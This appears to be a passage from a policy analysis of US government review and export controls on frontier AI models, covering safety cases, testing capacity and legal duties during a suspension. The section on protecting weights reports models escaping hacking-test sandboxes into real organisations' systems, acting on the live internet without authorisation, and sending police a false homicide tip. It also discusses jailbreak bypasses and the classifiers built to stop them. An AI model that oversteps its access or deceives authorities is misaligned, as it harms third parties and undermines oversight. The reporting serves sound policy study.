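A developer can still write a sound safety case around such a list by assuming that the list will change. The case could state the largest number of organisations it covers and the login security each of them needs. If the government then approved more, Anthropic would check the new organisations before opening their accounts, and could refuse them, because Lutnick's decision permitted access but did not require Anthropic to supply anyone. A month's grace would be far too long, since a new account can do damage on its first day. The simplest protection is monitoring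 good enough to catch a hostile account that officials had approved, so that the safety case would still hold after a bad addition to the list.

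## What a government permission vouches for

A safety case can use any evidence that supports one of its claims, so Anthropic could in principle cite the Commerce Department's permission in a safety case for Mythos 5. Anthropic would first have to know what officials had found. An alcohol licence, for example, is some evidence that a restaurant's owner has no serious criminal record, but not that the kitchen is clean.

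### Lutnick's two letters

Lutnick's letter of June 26 was mainly a decision about export licences. It restored access to Mythos 5 for the approved organisations and Anthropic's own foreign employees, after the department had evaluated "diversion risks". In export control, diversion means that goods end up with someone other than the approved buyer, as when a university orders chips and passes them to an army. Officials who study that risk look mostly at the buyer, such as who owns it and who else it deals with.

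Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor, but he did not explain which safeguards he meant. The model had no cybersecurity classifiers, so he may have meant the restrictions on who could log in, Anthropic's records of what users did, or something the two sides had agreed in private. Axios saw the letter and could not tell exactly how Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns. The sentence is therefore weak evidence that officials found the model itself safe to supply. The safest reading is that they thought it unlikely to reach foreign adversaries through these particular organisations.

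On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. On X he again cited an evaluation as the reason, this time of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. In another post he wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". "Approve" is a much stronger word, and a developer could reasonably cite it, but Lutnick did not describe the analysis or say what Fable 5 had to do to pass.

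The conditions in the second letter are more informative. Anthropic committed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols and standards for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department could bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter's closing paragraph, quoted in the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

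These terms are strong evidence that the permission should not be treated as a substitute for safeguards. Officials withdrew the controls on the understanding that Anthropic would keep looking for risks and fixing them. If Anthropic had then stopped monitoring its users because officials were satisfied, it would have broken the promise they relied on. The detailed terms are not public, so officials might have taken over some of this work, but neither side has published anything that suggests they did.

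The government also settled for less than it first wanted. White House officials initially told WIRED that the models could return only if Anthropic guaranteed that nobody could get around the guardrails on any of its frontier models, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Security experts thought this might be impossible, and Anthropic had said much the same at launch. By letting the models return anyway, officials accepted some residual risk, the risk that remains after all safeguards and restrictions are applied. They never said how much, and a developer needs at least a rough estimate before it can compare the government's judgment with its own threshold.

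### What the June 2 executive order offers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the export controls, setting up the process that officials were supposed to use instead of emergency letters. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave security agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmark, or set of tests, for the advanced hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

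The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model it is building is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and choose those partners together with the government. The public might wait much longer than 30 days, because under the order that period comes before the partners get the model. News reports often describe it as a review before public release.

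Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Under a standard clause at the end, nobody can go to court to enforce any right or benefit from the order, so a developer could not use the order itself to hold officials to a favourable decision.

The benchmark measures how well a model can hack, which indicates how dangerous it is but not how well the developer has contained it. If the NSA tested the model underneath Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without any classifiers, both products would get the same score. A low score would be useful news for a developer, but it would not cover biological weapons or the chance that the model itself does something reckless.

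The order tells the agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", and a developer could still make good use of them. If the NSA told Anthropic that Mythos 5 could break into a certain kind of network without help, Anthropic should put that finding in its safety case, because it comes from experts with no stake in selling the model. Anthropic would then be relying on a test result for the claim that the test supports, which is a much better reason for confidence than the fact that officials allowed the model's release.

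The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the process could miss a problem if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find it. The report also notes that the order doesn't define "covered frontier model" and relies on existing budgets, and that the government's store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

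The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that voluntary frameworks tend to become standards of care once most of an industry has joined. A developer that stayed out might then look careless. But taking part does not show that a developer was careful, since it only has to hand over the model and answer questions.

### A seven-page framework that nobody may read

Officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline and went through it with selected companies on August 4. They decided not to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026) noted that most smaller and open-source developers were not at that meeting.

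Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the meetings. The framework covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, the government would keep a model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would review the models, with no single office in charge. Officials asked companies to submit models as close as possible to the planned release version.

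That last request is sensible, because test results from an early version may not apply to the final one. The other terms are mostly about keeping the model safe while officials have it. None of the reported terms sets a standard that a developer's safeguards must meet. If there is no such standard, passing the review means only that nobody objected strongly enough to stop the release. With several agencies involved, it could also be hard to find out who reviewed what.

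The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework on September 1, as its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) explains. On October 30 the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) examines the index that came with the reply. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. As of early November, no court appeared to have ruled on the government's reasons for withholding it.

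Another entry in the index covers 28 records, almost all emails to AI labs, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it must withhold the records because it derived the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the White House's cyber office. So in at least some cases the process seems to have started with the developers' own customers. If a lab assumes that officials picked and investigated a cleared partner from scratch, it may be relying partly on its own earlier choice of customer. It is unknown how much officials checked each partner before clearing it.

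### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The June 12 letter to Anthropic was a legal order, but the government sought to limit access to GPT-5.6 without one. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first, and calls this the first such request before a launch. Lutnick spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 24 and, according to Axios' source, wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" the model.

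OpenAI went along with this on June 26 but objected publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. O'Brien's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that about 20 customers got the model and that the administration had approved them. OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

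OpenAI kept its safeguards on for these customers. Classifiers checked answers as the model wrote them, and in risky cases the system paused while a larger model reviewed the conversation. Flagged activity could also lead OpenAI to review the whole account. OpenAI expected this to block or delay some legitimate work, and one purpose of the preview was to find out how much. This approach is close to the combination of a list and a safeguard that did best in the invented example, though GPT-5.6 was probably an easier case than Mythos 5, since OpenAI judged GPT-5.6 better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out whole attacks.

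The general release came on July 9, after more government testing. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had approved it. A White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause against licensing in the June 2 order.

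If that statement is accurate, OpenAI has no government approval to rely on. It released GPT-5.6 on its own judgment, after officials had tested the model and made suggestions. The same would apply to any developer that went through the voluntary process, and the White House could cite the statement if a company later tried to share the blame with the government.

The statement is hard to reconcile with how officials behaved. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the process is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models offline. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* reported in July that labs' lists of early partners would now need explicit government approval, although an official told CNBC that the government does not "provide approvals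 for AI releases". The critics are probably right that a lab could not safely refuse.

But the critics' point does little to help a developer that wants to rely on the government's permission, because officials can have the power to stop a release without promising anything about the releases they allow. On the evidence of June and July, the government used something like a veto, which delayed labs as a licensing system would, but it gave them no certificate and accepted none of the responsibility that usually comes with a licence.

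If officials insisted on a particular change to the model and that change later caused harm, OpenAI could fairly say that the decision was partly theirs. Without a record of the demand, it might struggle to prove this. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). In August 2026 five Democratic U.S. senators asked the administration what legal authority it had for any changes it demanded, including informally, and how it kept a record of them.

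### The small agency that does the testing

The best evidence that the government can judge safeguards is its test of Fable 5. Researchers at CAISI, the government's testing centre, tested the safeguards from before and after the June repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic, the only public source for this verdict.

The verdict is also odd because the older safeguards were the ones on the model when the department ordered it offline. Either the department's testers rated those safeguards more highly than Lutnick did, or the order was about something other than their quality. In both cases, a developer would learn more from the testers' report than from Lutnick's decisions.

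In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Sexton's memo for Third Way gave $15 million. The lower figure is safer to use because it describes the yearly allocation as of November, while the higher one may include other money. Either budget is very small for the work involved. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics chip time to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1.50 an hour, that one kind of test on one family of models cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISI's yearly budget.

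The centre's problems go beyond money. Its director was out within days of starting in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in since. It has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and members of Congress began asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Others fear that the White House will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes. (The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

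The June 2 order divided testing among several security agencies and did not give CAISI the central role, as the Center for AI Safety noted in *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The NSA has far more money than CAISI and some of the world's best hackers, so officials can probably judge a model's hacking ability very well. There is much less reason to think they can judge how a developer monitors customer accounts or how an AI agent behaves over a long task. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing agents in the real world. A tester who checks only that an agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

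### What the FAA knew about the Boeing 737 MAX

A small agency has to get much of its evidence from the companies it reviews, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that relying on this evidence can have terrible results even at a large agency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft in March 2017. Two of them crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings.

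Under a long-standing arrangement, Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. During development, Boeing changed MCAS so that it could act at low speeds and move the tail surface much further than originally designed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. The group did not know how widely MCAS could now operate and left it out of its report. Airlines' manuals and training materials then left it out too.

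The FAA based its view of MCAS on what Boeing had told it, so an airline that treated the certificate as an independent check on MCAS was largely trusting Boeing. Boeing itself could not learn anything new about MCAS from the approval.

The same circularity can arise for an AI developer. Anthropic has promised to have its technical staff work alongside government evaluators and to give them computing power for their tests. OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer questions about GPT-5.6. The trusted partners seem to come from the labs' customer lists. Evaluators with $10 million a year could hardly manage without this help, but it means that part of the government judgment a developer receives is the developer's own evidence.

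The FAA certified that the 737 MAX met published safety standards, whereas neither of Lutnick's letters is known to contain a similar finding. But the comparison understates what AI evaluators can check. They can run the model themselves and try to break it, as CAISI did with Fable 5, and need not take the developer's word for how it behaves. They cannot easily see from outside how the developer runs its service, though. A test of the ordinary product, for instance, would probably not have revealed the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

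How strong a government permission is as evidence depends on which claim the developer wants it to support and whether officials learned anything on their own.

| Claim in Anthropic's safety case | What the government's involvement adds |
|---|---|
| The approved organisations are not fronts for a foreign military | Probably a good deal, since officials evaluated diversion and have intelligence that Anthropic lacks |
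| The organisations protect their logins well | Nothing known, since officials have not said whether they checked |
| Anthropic would notice an approved user attacking a hospital | Nothing, since the June 30 terms contain Anthropic's promise to look for such risks and no finding that it can |
| Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are hard to get past | Something, though only Anthropic has described CAISI's results |
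| The model would not help someone make a biological weapon | Little, since the benchmark and the dispute in June were about hacking |

### The case for speed and secrecy

The administration has a reasonable defence of how it acted. Models with new abilities arrive every few months, while Congress can take years to pass a law. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, told Semafor that officials had dealt with their concerns about Anthropic "in just two weeks". A formal procedure with hearings might have kept Mythos 5 away from defenders for longer.

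There are also good reasons for secrecy. If the benchmark were published, developers would know what to train for, and attackers might learn which skills officials fear most. Thieves would know whose passwords to steal if they had a list of the organisations with Mythos 5 logins. The government withheld the records on the grounds that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security", which may well be true of the test questions and the names of partners.

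The case for secrecy is much harder to believe for the programme's rules than for its benchmark. A critic quoted in The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who also asked for the document, argued that final agency decisions like this one are clear examples of public records.

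Critics on the left and the right mostly fear that officials will refuse permission for bad reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but it wants Congress to require disclosure and court review. It warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that the government needs no statute, threshold or published reasons to act against a company, which leaves the courts with nothing to examine. It cites Emil Michael, a Pentagon official who helps lead the White House's AI task force, as saying the government would likely use export controls again on a company that did not "cooperate".

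Chatham House also objects that the order, which was meant to reduce the danger from Fable 5, cut off allied governments' AI safety institutes along with other foreign users. These institutes are among those best placed to measure that danger, and Britain's was still testing Fable 5 when Anthropic released it. Cutting them off weakened the evidence the government needs to judge what the models can do.

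Officials who can punish a company by refusing a release can also reward one by allowing it, which matters just as much to a developer deciding whether to rely on a permission. The Center for American Progress raises the possibility that a president could block one company's model and allow one from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Nobody has shown that this happened in 2026. But as long as officials keep their reasons secret, a favoured company could not tell whether they had allowed its model because it was safe or because they liked the company.

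Officials could fix much of this without revealing secrets. With each permission, they could publish a page stating which version of the model they tested, which dangers they tested for, and what they did not examine. Lutnick could have attached such a page to the June 26 letter without naming any organisation on the list.

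## What a developer must do while access is suspended

Lutnick's letter of June 12 required Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 away from foreign nationals unless the government gave permission. The published parts of the letter did not require the company to repair Fable 5, protect its files or warn anybody. But Fable 5 still existed, Anthropic's American employees could lawfully go on using it, and newspapers soon printed the words that had got past its safeguards. A developer in that position has some legal duties, though fewer than one might expect, and others that the law does not impose but that it would be careless to neglect.

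### Obeying the order

Cutting off the right people is hard because many users don't choose which model they use. A company's sales software may send questions to Fable 5 automatically, or switch to the newest model whenever one comes out. In a note to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that a deemed export could occur if a foreign employee used such a tool. A developer can close most of these routes by switching the model off on its own servers, if the cloud companies that resell it do the same.

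The developer must then decide how far beyond the order to go. Anthropic switched off both models for Americans too, which the letter did not require. This was probably unavoidable for Fable 5 on the first night, because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time and export law allows civil penalties even for accidental violations.

The case for a total shutdown of Mythos 5 is weaker. Only a few organisations, all chosen by Anthropic, had access. A bank could probably have used its personnel records to identify its American security staff within a few days, and Anthropic could perhaps have reopened those accounts without waiting for Lutnick's list. Anthropic may have decided that one mistake by one bank was too great a risk when the letter threatened criminal penalties. But a developer that suspends more access than the order requires is responsible for some of the resulting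 harm, so it should at least reconsider the wider suspension after the first night.

Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use either model until June 26. They could presumably still work on a classifier, since the letter named only the two models, but they could not test it on Fable 5. A developer that needs particular engineers for a repair should apply for their licences first. The bureau might well refuse, but officials would at least have to choose between a strict ban and a quick repair.

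### Protecting a model that nobody can buy

Switching off a service does not make the weights any harder to steal. Lutnick said he feared the models would reach foreign military intelligence, and a stolen copy would be much more useful to a spy agency than an account. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a December Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were at, or just below, the third level of a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. A company at that level can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. If that was also true in June, the order did little to prevent theft of the weights, which is the route a foreign military would most want to use.

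Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security in early April, before the order, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Most teams had met their goals by early summer.

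By Anthropic's own account, this effort missed the places where models are tested, especially those run by outside firms. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which the company published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident. The models were running without the usual safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with a testing firm. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything. One of the models was Mythos 5. Days later, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions on the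 live internet in one of the institute's own tests.

Anthropic dated the earliest of its three incidents to April and did not link any of them to the suspension. But none involved a customer, so suspending sales would not have prevented them. A suspension might even lead to more testing of this kind, since engineers repairing one safeguard have to attack the model repeatedly, perhaps with other safeguards off.

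Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and built a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if it detects a model trying to leave its test environment. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents.

In October Anthropic reported more cases, which it considered much less serious, and said it had cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. At least one came from a researcher's use of Mythos 5 at work, not from a test. In another, a model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it on September 28. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's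 *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A developer that is still allowed to use a suspended model internally needs to monitor its own staff and testers about as closely as its customers, and to review the results sooner than Anthropic did in the Philadelphia case.

Because of its 30-day retention rule, Anthropic also held records of what users had done between June 9 and June 12. Searching these records was probably the best way to find out whether anyone else had used the Amazon researchers' technique, or whether the reported suspicion about a China-linked group had any basis. Anthropic's June 30 account of its work describes tests of the technique but does not mention such a search.

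The 30-day retention period also sets a deadline for preserving evidence. The earliest Fable 5 records would have expired on about July 9, eight days after the model came back. If the talks with the government had lasted until August, Anthropic would have deleted the evidence during the dispute unless it had made an exception. The current terms let Anthropic keep data for longer during a safety investigation, and a developer should probably open one on the first day of any suspension. For some customers there might now be no records to keep, because Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5 with no stored data until the version that stores records in customers' own cloud accounts is ready.

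Mythos 5's records need more protection than most because its users were looking for flaws in their own software, and the records presumably describe some flaws that nobody had fixed yet.

### Repairing Fable 5

The published parts of the order did not require Anthropic to repair Fable 5 while nobody could use it. But Anthropic wanted to sell the model again, and officials wanted the company to close the bypass. Anthropic still considered the bypass minor after two weeks of reviewing the Amazon report with the government and Amazon, but it trained a new classifier.

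Anthropic says the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of attempts. When an attempt gets through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker, according to the company. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports a blocking rate of 99.9%, which would mean one failure in 1,000 attempts instead of up to one in 100, but Anthropic's own figure is safer to use.

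Both figures cover a single known technique. An attacker who finds it blocked will reword the request or try something else, so tests on variations written by people who had not seen the classifier's training examples would be better evidence. Anthropic published no results from such tests. However, CAISI tested the repaired safeguards, which is more outside checking than most repairs of this kind get.

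Anthropic did not say how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flags. As a hypothetical example, if programmers made a million harmless requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 200, it would cause 5,000 extra interruptions a day. The technique it is meant to stop seems to have given attackers almost nothing new.

Requests that the new classifier blocks still go to Opus 4.8, an older model that could find the same flaws, so users may get much the same help. This fits Anthropic's aim of withholding only the abilities that other models lack. It also suggests that the repair did more to satisfy the government than to keep attackers from finding these flaws.

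Anthropic made several commitments, and the June 30 letter made keeping them a condition of staying free of the controls. Before broadly releasing a model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards. When it finds a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguard for independent testing. It will also share its threat intelligence reports with officials before publishing them.

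The company also opened a programme for outside researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5, and said it was creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using against a power grid, it promised to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it had confirmed the severity.

These promises are sensible, although a deadline in hours would be easier to check than "quickly." They may also discourage developers from looking hard for flaws and reporting them all, because the government took Fable 5 offline after a partner reported a flaw. Officials who want honest reports should say in advance which findings would not lead to a suspension.

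### Customers, defenders and weaker models

Anthropic announced the shutdown on the evening of the order and said that its other models would stay available, but customers needed more information. Greenberg Traurig advised them to find every tool that could call the two models, including through an alias or automatic switching, and to record when access stopped and which model replaced each one. A company also has to check that the replacement suits its purpose. If a hospital had approved Fable 5 for sorting patients' messages, it could not assume that Opus 4.8 would sort them equally well. A developer can help by publishing the exact names of the models it has switched off and explaining what will happen to any further requests for them.

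Defenders may lose more when access is suspended. Suppose Mythos 5 had found 40 flaws in a power company's software by June 11 and engineers had repaired ten. The company would still have 30 flaws to fix, without the tool it was using to write the repairs. Anthropic could not lawfully give the model back to the company's foreign engineers, but it could help the company continue with Opus 4.8. Some partners waited longer than others because restrictions on Mythos 5 remained for organisations outside the United States after June 30, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

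These delays matter more if defenders have little time. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). If that means six months, a two-week suspension would take up about 8% of that time. The companies that signed sell the tools that defenders would buy, but many security professionals had made a similar argument in June.

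During a suspension, attackers can still use other models. The behaviour in the Amazon report was available from Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model throughout. A developer that withdraws its best model should expect some of the people who would have misused it to move to its next best, and should look for them there. For Anthropic, this may be harder than it was on the suspended model, because its 30-day minimum for data retention applies only to its Fable and Mythos models, and some business customers can use older ones without Anthropic storing their data.

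### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier models to take effect, has applied since January 2026. Its text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, because a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

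Most of these duties continue during a suspension. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, manages the risks of using the model internally and responds to serious incidents. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months, through a confidential portal run by Cal OES, the governor's emergency services office. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny.

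The transparency report is the exception, because a developer must publish one only when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Giving someone a model mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so Anthropic could let CAISI test the repaired Fable 5 without publishing a new report. It is less clear whether the return to the market on July 1 required one. Anthropic changed a classifier outside the model and did not report changing the model itself, so the modification was probably not substantial. SB 53 largely leaves developers to explain in their own frameworks how they decide what counts as substantial.

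A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the definition is narrow. The theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury. If spies had copied Fable 5 in June, this part of the law would not have required Anthropic to tell California until somebody was hurt. The Amazon researchers' finding would not have counted either. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and entered another company's systems in the summer, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

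*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement laws like SB 53, concludes that California will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. This seems right, and a simple improvement would be to make the theft of a frontier model's weights reportable even if no one has been hurt.

Anthropic's best argument in June was that other AI models could do the same things. That argument would carry less weight under SB 53, which excludes the risk from information people can already get elsewhere only if the other source is not a foundation model. A developer could not meet that test by showing that GPT-5.5 gives the same answer, but might by showing that a textbook does.

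New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the act resembles California's law in many ways but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Incident reports must state whether the incident involved internal use, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher, and only the attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write more detailed rules.

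Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie. The federal proposals for incident reports and shutdown powers have not become law.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is in this category. Developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect both the model and the equipment it runs on from attack. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic signed in 2025, adds deadlines for a first report, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms. Serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of weights, have a five-day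 deadline, so the code covers the case that California's law leaves out.

These duties begin when a developer places a model on the European market. The act largely excludes models kept entirely for research, but Fable 5 went on sale worldwide on June 9, and the act treats the first supply of a model as placing it on the market. Taking a model offline three days or three weeks later probably does not undo that, especially if the developer plans to bring it back.

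The European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model, withdraw it or recall it. It may first open a formal dialogue, and if the developer offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This is similar to what Anthropic and Lutnick negotiated in June, but a published law sets out the Commission's power and its conditions. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, too late to apply to the June suspension. A developer that disobeys can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

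An American suspension could make these European duties hard to fulfil. The act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it. Under an order like Lutnick's, Anthropic would need an American licence to give foreign officials that access. It could still send them its own test results, subject to export law, but the Commission would have to rely on the company's account of how the model behaved.

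### Warnings and recalls after a sale

American courts have long dealt with companies that discover a danger after selling a product. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, which many state courts consult, would require a warning if a reasonable seller would give one. A court would consider four things:

- whether the seller knows, or ought to know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
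- whether the seller can identify the people to warn, and can assume that they don't know about the risk
- whether a warning can reach them and they can act on it
- whether the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them

Anthropic could easily warn its customers about a danger to them. But the Amazon technique mainly endangered other people, whose software an attacker might examine with Fable 5, and Anthropic had no list of them. A detailed public warning might also have taught the technique to more attackers. In such a case, it is better to tell customers that the model has a flaw and give the details only to people who can help repair it.

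The restatement imposes narrower liability for recalls. A seller can be liable for failing to recall a product with reasonable care if a government directive under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily. Lutnick's letter imposed a licence requirement for foreigners, so it may not have been a recall order. Anthropic's decision to withdraw the models from Americans as well looks more like a voluntary recall, which Anthropic would have had to carry out with reasonable care.

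Withdrawing a hosted model is much easier than recalling cars, because customers have no copies of it. But they still have the code that Fable 5 wrote for them. If a developer suspended a model because it had been inserting security flaws into the code it wrote, switching it off would not fix software already in use, and a warning would be the only remedy. Courts have not settled whether a hosted AI model is a product, which partly determines what a developer might have to pay for a poor warning.

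| Duty | Where it comes from | Does it depend on the model being on the market? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep foreign nationals out | The June 12 order | No, since it covered Anthropic's own staff |
| Follow the published framework, secure weights, assess internal use | SB 53 | No |
| Publish a transparency report | SB 53 | Yes, it comes due at or before release |
| Report critical safety incidents | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | No, though California's definition usually requires that someone has come to harm |
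| Reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, protect the model | EU AI Act | The developer must have put it on the EU market, but a suspension probably does not end the duty |
| Warn about dangers found after sale | State product law, if it applies to AI models | The developer must have sold it at some point |
| Preserve and search records, repair and retest, help customers switch | Good practice, and in part Anthropic's commitments to the government | No |

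### Secrets that the companies kept themselves

On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact discovery dates.

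The models were not on sale, so a government had no public access to suspend. The National Security Agency had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, but the companies' statement suggested that they were continuing it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). Since nobody is known to have been harmed, the findings were probably not a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law's rules on frameworks and internal use still applied, but they leave developers to decide how to handle a discovery like this one.

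Anthropic had been more open about earlier discoveries. In July it published papers on two cryptographic findings, including an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. It had shared that attack with HAWK's designers in June and coordinated the announcement with them. A flaw in a proposed method does little harm, because people can repair or drop the method before relying on it. The December weaknesses are in cryptography already in use, which takes years to replace. The two companies brought forward their own move to the newer standards to the first half of 2027.

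Because of the secrecy, everyone else must decide how urgently to replace their systems without knowing which weaknesses the companies found. Outside experts also cannot check the claim that there is no immediate threat, although the companies did give the government a chance to. Keeping the methods secret protects people only as long as nobody can get the same models to find the weaknesses again. Both companies said they had tightened security around their most capable models and were adding safeguards to the models they use internally and those they sell, to prevent them from helping to develop new attacks.

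## Who is liable when a permitted model is misused

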